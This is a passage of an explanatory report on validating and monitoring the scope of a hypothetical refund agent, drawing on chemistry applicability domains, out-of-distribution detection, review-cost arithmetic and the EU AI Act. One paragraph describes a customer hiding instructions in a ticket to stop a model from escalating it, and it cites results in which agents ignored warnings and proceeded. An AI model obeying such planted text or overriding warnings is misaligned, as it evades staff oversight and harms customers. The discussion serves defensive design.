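Cross-validation, in which each part of the training data takes a turn as the test set, did not reveal the drop, which occurred in four different kinds of model. A random subset as small as the one without close relatives scored 0.73, so size was not the cause. Almendra and Falcao conclude that the passage of time makes prediction harder in ways that structural novelty does not explain. They may be right, but their recent compounds were also much less similar to the training data than the compounds left after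 they removed close relatives (0.29 against 0.47), so some of the extra loss may come from structure. *Beyond the hype*, an older comparison, found a similar fall, from 0.49 on a random split to 0.18 on later publications.

Random splits don't always inflate a model's score this much. In *Feature Space Selection and Heterogeneous Effect Estimation for Blood-Brain Barrier Permeability* (2026), moving to a scaffold split lowered the best AUROC only from 0.972 to 0.959, although the result became less precise. A split can also underestimate performance. *A Systematic Survey and Benchmark of Deep Learning for Molecular Property Prediction* (2026) cites work by Sheridan in which the splits with the least similar test compounds gave overly pessimistic estimates and time splits gave the most realistic ones. Most public chemical benchmarks lack the dates needed for a time split, but a shop's requests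 have them.

The shop can use the two kinds of split to test different things. It can calibrate the detector on requests up to September, then check whether the false alarm rate stays as low on October's requests. It can use the withheld groups to measure how well the detector detects new kinds of request.

### Near misses and absurdities

Machine-learning researchers usually build out-of-distribution (OOD) tests by treating one collection of images as familiar and taking unfamiliar images from collections that share no categories with it. *OpenOOD* (2022) distinguishes near-OOD images, which show new kinds of object, from far-OOD images, which also look obviously different in style. If the familiar images are photographs of everyday objects, handwritten digits are far-OOD.

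The usual measure is FPR@95, which *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) defines as the false positive rate on out-of-distribution cases when the true positive rate on familiar cases is 95%. The name is confusing because "positive" here means accepted. An FPR@95 of 30% means that the detector misses 30% of out-of-scope cases when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones.

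For refunds, a split payment is a near miss, a request to change a delivery address is further away, and a request for a history essay is absurd. Suppose a detector flags every essay but only one split payment in ten. On a test set of 180 essays and 20 split payments, it detects 91%. If real out-of-scope requests consist of three near misses for every absurd request, it detects about 33%. The shop should report a detection rate for each group. Tests that pair a task the agent should do with an almost identical one it should refuse are a good model for writing near misses.

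Each group also needs enough examples. If the detector flags 16 of 20 split payments, its true detection rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%.

The chemists can also check whether predictions for a withheld molecule were really worse, because the molecule has a measured value. An OOD benchmark doesn't allow this check, since it records only which collection an image came from. The shop can do the same check for its agent by running it on the out-of-scope examples in a copy of the payment system that moves no money.

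### Accuracy gained and cases lost

*QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* (Toma, Gadaleta and colleagues, 2018) tests models that predict how strongly drugs bind to proteins in the blood. It gives unusually complete results, reporting each model's performance on held-out compounds before and after removing those outside its applicability domain. The measure $r^2$ is the share of variation a model explains.

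| Model | Compounds kept | $r^2$, before and after | Typical error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compounds, logarithmic scale | 98% | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0.68 → 0.65 |
| All compounds, square-root scale | 87% | 0.70 → 0.72 | 0.17 → 0.16 |
| All compounds, CORAL software | 77% | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.17 → 0.12 |
| Acids only | 96% | 0.72 → 0.73 | 0.17 → 0.17 |
| Bases only | 60% | 0.46 → 0.50 | 0.20 → 0.21 |
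| Neutral compounds only | 50% | 0.47 → 0.75 | 0.19 → 0.16 |
| Zwitterions only (both charges at once) | 62% | 0.46 → 0.86 | 0.21 → 0.23 |

The filter helped the CORAL model most. It removed 23% of the compounds, which accounted for roughly 60% of the squared error, although $r^2$ rose by only 0.05. In the first row, the filter removed only two of 98 compounds, which accounted for about a tenth of the squared error.

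The last row has the largest gain in $r^2$ but is the least convincing. The test set had eight zwitterions, so the 0.86 describes only five compounds, and the typical error on those five was larger than on all eight. By the study's own formula, $r^2$ could be 0.86 with that error only if the measured values varied more than numbers between 0 and 1 can. The 0.86 may be a squared correlation, which ignores constant offsets, or a misprint. For bases, $r^2$ also rose while the typical error grew. A shop should judge its detector by the failures it lets through, because they are harder to misread.

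Toma and colleagues also tried several ways of defining the domain and reported the one that worked best for each model, so their gains are probably somewhat overstated.

Khurshid, Loganathan and Duvinage (2024), in *Comparative Evaluation of Applicability Domain Definition Methods for Regression Models*, turned the trade-off round. They fixed a limit on the average error and measured what share of test cases each method could accept before exceeding it. The work came out of vaccine manufacturing but used five public data sets, with results averaged over several prediction models:

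| Method | California house prices | Boston house prices | Energy use of buildings | Age of abalone | Wine quality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of an ensemble | 48% | 68% | 75% | 67% | 53% | 62% |
| Leverage | 68% | 60% | 27% | 58% | 27% | 48% |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 36% | 72% | 30% | 54% | 40% | 46% |
| Cosine similarity to neighbours | 5% | 10% | 62% | 5% | 32% | 23% |

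No method was best on every dataset. The spread of an ensemble had the best average, but leverage did best on California house prices and neighbour distance did best on Boston house prices. Leverage came last in the Ames comparison, and a nearest-neighbour rule gave the best trade-off in the bioconcentration study by Sahigara and colleagues. In image recognition, *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) compared 40 methods and also found no consistent winner.

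Khurshid and colleagues also tested a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are probability distributions, so its predictions vary from run to run. They used that variation to decide which of the network's predictions to accept, and accepted 68% of cases on average but only 39% for Boston. The 68% is not directly comparable with the figures in the table, because a more accurate model can accept more cases under the same error limit, however good its detector is. They also chose the test cases at random, which favours methods based on disagreement, and set the error limit using the test results.

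No method is a safe default on this evidence. The shop should try two or three on its own tasks, including one based on neighbours and one based on disagreement, and keep whichever lets through the fewest failures at an acceptance share that works for the shop.

### How a detector can look better than it is

| Failure | How it shows | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop chose the threshold or method on the test set | Results get worse on fresh tasks | Choose on one set of tests and report results on another |
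| The shop narrowed the domain until the success rate looked good | The success rate is near 100%, but the acceptance share is low or missing | Report both numbers, and fix the exclusions before the final test |
| Flagged tasks succeed as often as accepted ones | For example, 7 failures in 80 flagged tests (9%) and 33 in 420 accepted ones (8%) | Drop the score, or find a descriptor that predicts failure |
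| The out-of-scope examples were too easy | Detection is near 100% overall but poor on near misses | Report each group separately |

Choosing a detector by its results on the test set can make a bad one look much better than it is. Suppose the shop tries seven worthless detectors on 100 tests with 8 failures, and each flags ten tests at random. Each detector has an 18% chance of catching at least two failures. If they work independently, the chance that at least one of the seven does so is about 75%. The shop could then report that its detector caught a quarter of all failures by flagging a tenth of the tasks.

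Once the detector is in use, staff take over the flagged tasks, so the shop may never find out whether the agent would have succeeded on them as often as on accepted tasks. To check, the shop could have the agent draft refunds for 100 randomly chosen flagged tasks each month, without issuing them, and compare the drafts with what the clerks decided. If 96 of the 100 drafts match, the agent did about as well on them as on ordinary single-item refunds, and flagging such tasks prevents very few mistakes.

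## Handling flagged tasks and revising the scope

When the hypothetical shop's detector flags a refund request, somebody still has to handle it. A customer who paid half by gift card is as entitled to a refund as one who paid by card, so the agent shouldn't decline every flagged request.

### Five responses to an alarm

| Response | What it suits | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the customer | A missing or ambiguous detail | "Please refund my order", from a customer with two orders |
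| Do only the steps that can be undone | A problem that appears partway through | The customer's card has expired, so the agent drafts a gift-card credit and stops |
| Work under review | Tasks with few or no tests, where the agent may well succeed | A refund in US dollars, which a clerk approves before the payment |
| Hand over | Tasks on which the agent often fails, or for which it lacks access | Part of a discounted bundle |
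| Decline | Requests that the shop does not allow or offer | A history essay |

The choice depends mostly on why the alarm went off, so the detector should report the feature that triggered it along with the score.

That feature also speeds up the clerk's work. After a bare refusal, the clerk has to go through the whole order. If the alarm reads "€40 by card, €60 by gift card, no tests of split payments", the clerk can go straight to checking how the agent divided the money.

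Sometimes no single feature causes the flag. For the €20 order with 14 planned tool calls, the explanation should be that orders of this size usually take five or six calls. For the kettle, the clerk should see the conflicting plans, because it is unclear who pays the return postage.

The agent is a poor choice for deciding what happens to a flagged task. *How to Build an AI Support Agent* (Tech With RJ, 2026) describes a system in which ordinary code decides, before the language model writes anything, whether to send a support ticket to a person, decline it or let the model draft an answer. If the model made this decision, a customer could hide instructions in a ticket to stop the model from escalating it, and a model update could suddenly change the routing. A model that both decides and answers also tends to favour answering.

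The system came ninth out of 1,349 in a programming contest, which is weak evidence of how it would handle real payments. But the last concern is consistent with the AgentAbstain results, in which agents often saw a warning and went ahead anyway.

### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose a full review takes €12 of a clerk's time, and an undetected failure costs the shop €60 on top of redoing the refund. If $p$ is the chance of failure, $r$ the cost of a review and $L$ the loss that a review prevents, a review pays when

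$$p > \frac{r}{L} = \frac{12}{60} = 20\%$$

The shop assumes that in-scope tasks fail 8% of the time, the average over all its tests. This is a cautious estimate for single-item refunds, which failed 3.5% of the time. If flagged tasks fail 35% of the time, the shop should review them and let the agent handle in-scope tasks on its own.

If a failure costs €600, perhaps because the shop would lose a large business customer, the threshold for review falls to 2%, so even single-item refunds need one. A flagged task could run without review if a failure would cost less than about €34. The decision therefore depends on the cost of failure as well as on scope. The OECD similarly asks whether a prediction is fit for its purpose even when the chemical is inside the domain.

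The shop can add the option of handing the task over. Suppose a clerk needs €20 of time to do a refund from scratch and makes no mistakes. Every failed refund then costs €20 to redo, whether or not a review caught it:

| Invented task | Chance of failure | Agent alone | Agent with review | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In scope | 8% | **€6.40** | €13.60 | €20 |
| Flagged | 35% | €28 | **€19** | €20 |
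| Part of a bundle | 55% | €44 | €23 | **€20** |
| In scope, failure costs €600 | 8% | €49.60 | **€13.60** | €20 |

When the agent has more than a 40% chance of failing, reviewing its work costs more than doing the work, so bundles should go straight to a clerk.

The 35% failure rate has to be measured on flagged tasks, and false alarms lower it. In the month when only about a quarter of flagged tasks were out of scope, about 18% of flagged tasks would fail if the agent failed on half of the out-of-scope ones and 8% of the rest. A €12 review would then cost slightly more than it saved. A €5 check of the feature that triggered the alarm would still save money if it caught the same errors, because it breaks even at a failure rate of about 8%.

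Reviewers also miss failures, especially when nearly every draft they see is correct. If they catch only half, the line rises from 20% to 40%, and the shop should give the 35% task to a clerk instead of reviewing it. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) notes that human review is a common safeguard for agents but not always recommended.

### Extending the scope with reviewed tasks

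The alcohol model in the OECD's guidance stops at heptanol. A chemist who needs predictions for octanol can measure its toxicity. If the result is close to the model's prediction, that supports extending the model's domain to octanol, but a single measurement would not justify extending it to alcohols with 18 carbon atoms.

Reviewed tasks can do the same for an agent. For each one, the shop should save the agent's draft before the clerk edits it, along with the clerk's decision and the task's descriptors. If the shop saves only the refund it finally paid, the agent's mistakes will appear in the reference set as successes.

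The shop also has to keep the failures. Suppose clerks review 30 foreign-currency refunds, approve 24 and correct six. The earlier tests included six such refunds, and the agent got them all right.

| What the shop adds to the six earlier tests | Record | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 24 approved refunds | 30 of 30 | 9.5% |
| All 30 reviewed refunds | 30 of 36 | About 30% |

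If the shop counted only the approved refunds, refunds in foreign currencies would appear to meet its 10% error limit. The agent would then start making these payments on its own while still getting about one in six wrong.

The six corrected refunds are also the most informative. If all six were in yen or other currencies without decimal places, and the other 24 were not, the shop has found a limit of the agent's ability. It can exclude those currencies by name and propose adding the rest to the validated scope, since the agent handled all 24 of those refunds correctly. It should then confirm that record on new tasks.

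Chemists sometimes discard compounds that fall just outside a model's domain, even though these compounds could show whether the domain can be wider. *QSAR Studies, Molecular Docking, Molecular Dynamics, Synthesis, and Biological Evaluation* describes a model of compounds active against tuberculosis. The researchers removed one compound from further analysis because it exceeded the leverage limit. The limit didn't depend on how well the model predicted the compound, so removing the compound was not a way of hiding errors.

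Using errors to define the domain is worse. *Predicting Blood–Brain Barrier Permeability from Experimental Data* reports a typical error of 0.435 for 199 test compounds inside the domain and 0.960 for 13 outside it, and treats the difference as confirming the boundary. But four of the 13 counted as outside only because their errors were more than three standard deviations, so some of the difference was guaranteed.

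If the standard deviation was close to the typical error over the whole test set, about 0.48, those four would account for at least 70% of the squared error in the outside group. The other nine, which were outside because of their structure, would then have a typical error of at most about 0.63. Counting the four as inside would raise the inside group's typical error to at least 0.48. The structural boundary may separate good predictions from bad ones much less sharply than it appears to in the published figures.

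Reviewing only flagged tasks also misses the failures that the detector let through, so the shop should have clerks review a small random sample of accepted tasks too. Whenever the shop adds a new kind of refund to the scope, it should add examples of that kind to the calibration set. Otherwise, the detector may keep flagging refunds that the agent has now been shown to handle.

### When old test results lapse

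A validated scope describes one agent in one setting. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the European regulation think tank CERRE, lists changes that can alter a system's risks, including a retrained model, new tools or prompts, reconfigured filters, and changes to human oversight. A wider group of users can also alter the risks, even if the system itself is unchanged.

CERRE also describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates the risk of surgery and passes its score to others that advise on anaesthesia and watch for complications. An update makes the first system more accurate for elderly patients, but the other systems may now receive scores outside the range their developers validated them on. The refund agent could have the same problem if an update to the order system changed how it records discounts.

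Changing the model can have a large effect on an agent's performance. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares agents that repair software. With the same surrounding software, the share of problems solved rose from 49.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73.2% with Claude Opus 4.

Changing the software around the model can matter as much. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison of SWE-agent, which is built for software repair, with a general-purpose alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with SWE-agent and 34% with the alternative, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46% and 12%, respectively.

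*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) looked at simulated retail customer service, which is closer to refunds. Changing only the software moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks out of 15. Chance variation between runs was about two tasks, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Other tests found that the software set-up had little effect on success. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three software set-ups on 642 coding tasks. Differences between models explained 2.7% of the variation in success, and differences between set-ups explained 0.3%. If about half the runs succeeded, 0.3% corresponds to a typical difference of nearly three percentage points between set-ups. A difference of that size could still push an agent past a 10% limit on failures.

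The software had a clearer effect on token use. One model used 1.3 million per solved task in one set-up and 2.6 million in another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, similarly found a modest effect on quality and a substantial effect on running time. All three set-ups in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* were designed for coding, which probably explains some of the contrast with the 34-point drops.

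An unchanged average can also hide new failures. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 22 agent benchmarks and found that different software could change which tasks a model solved without improving its overall score. They also scored how well each benchmark's ranking of models held up when the software changed, where 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.151 to 0.852.

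Suppose the invented agent passes 460 of the shop's 500 tests (92%) both before and after an update, but the new version gets 18 more bundle refunds right and 18 more single-item refunds wrong. Single-item failures rise from 14 to 32 out of 400, which raises the upper limit on their failure rate from 5.4% to about 11%. The agent now passes 36 of 40 bundle tests, which is still too few to meet the 10% limit. The shop has lost its only validated region without gaining another, even though the overall score hasn't changed.

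The shop should therefore compare versions test by test. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, it should also run the old version twice. If eight tests switch from pass to fail between those two runs, eight switches after the update are no cause for concern, but 25 would be.

EU product guidance, which CERRE summarises, does not require companies to repeat tests of aspects that a change leaves unaffected. That works for a tool used only for some refunds. It is harder to apply to a new language model, since nobody can say in advance which abilities have changed. A reasonable order for the shop is:

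1. Rerun the tests that use the changed part, starting with those where a failure would cost most. For a new model or system prompt, this means every test in the validated scope.
2. Recalibrate the detector. Planned tool calls, disagreement and stated confidence all come from the agent, so their normal values may have shifted, as happened with Dubey's monitors.
3. Retest the borderline and excluded regions, where a better model may have removed an old weakness.

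The agent needs new tests when it serves a new group of customers, because rerunning the old tests would show only that it can still handle the old customers' requests. For example, if the shop opens a branch in Japan, refunds in yen, which used to be rare, will make up most of that branch's work.

All of this requires knowing what has changed. *Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, recommends recording the model, the surrounding software's version, the environment and the data set's version with each result. The shop should also ask its model supplier for a version that won't change, or at least for notice of updates.

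### What the EU AI Act requires

Some of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems resemble parts of a scope statement. *Article 3*, as published by the European Commission, defines intended purpose as the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions. *Article 13*, as published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires the instructions for use to state that purpose, the accuracy found in testing, known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy, and any changes the provider planned in advance.

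The European Commission's *Article 26* requires companies that use such a system to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee it, and monitor how it works. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk covered by the Act, they must report this and suspend use.

An intended purpose can be much wider than a validated scope. A provider could name "customer refunds" as the purpose without having tested the agent on refunds for split payments. The required accuracy figures and limitations come closer to a validated scope, but neither Article 13 nor Article 26 requires a detector that checks each task.

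These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delays them until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. It left the text of Articles 13 and 26 unchanged. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the previous start date for Annex III uses was 2 August 2026, and the areas it covers include employment, education and access to essential services. An agent that ranks job applicants would fall within these areas, but an online shop's refund agent probably would not.

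Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company also takes on a provider's duties if it turns a general-purpose assistant into a high-risk system or substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk. The 2026 amendments require the original provider to tell the new one about known limitations and failure modes, unless the original provider had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A substantial modification also requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements, unless the provider planned and assessed the change at the outset.

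The Act sets no numerical threshold for how far a model's behaviour may change. The Joint Research Centre has described ways to measure such changes to help decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) covers only which systems are high-risk and leaves the duties to later guidelines.
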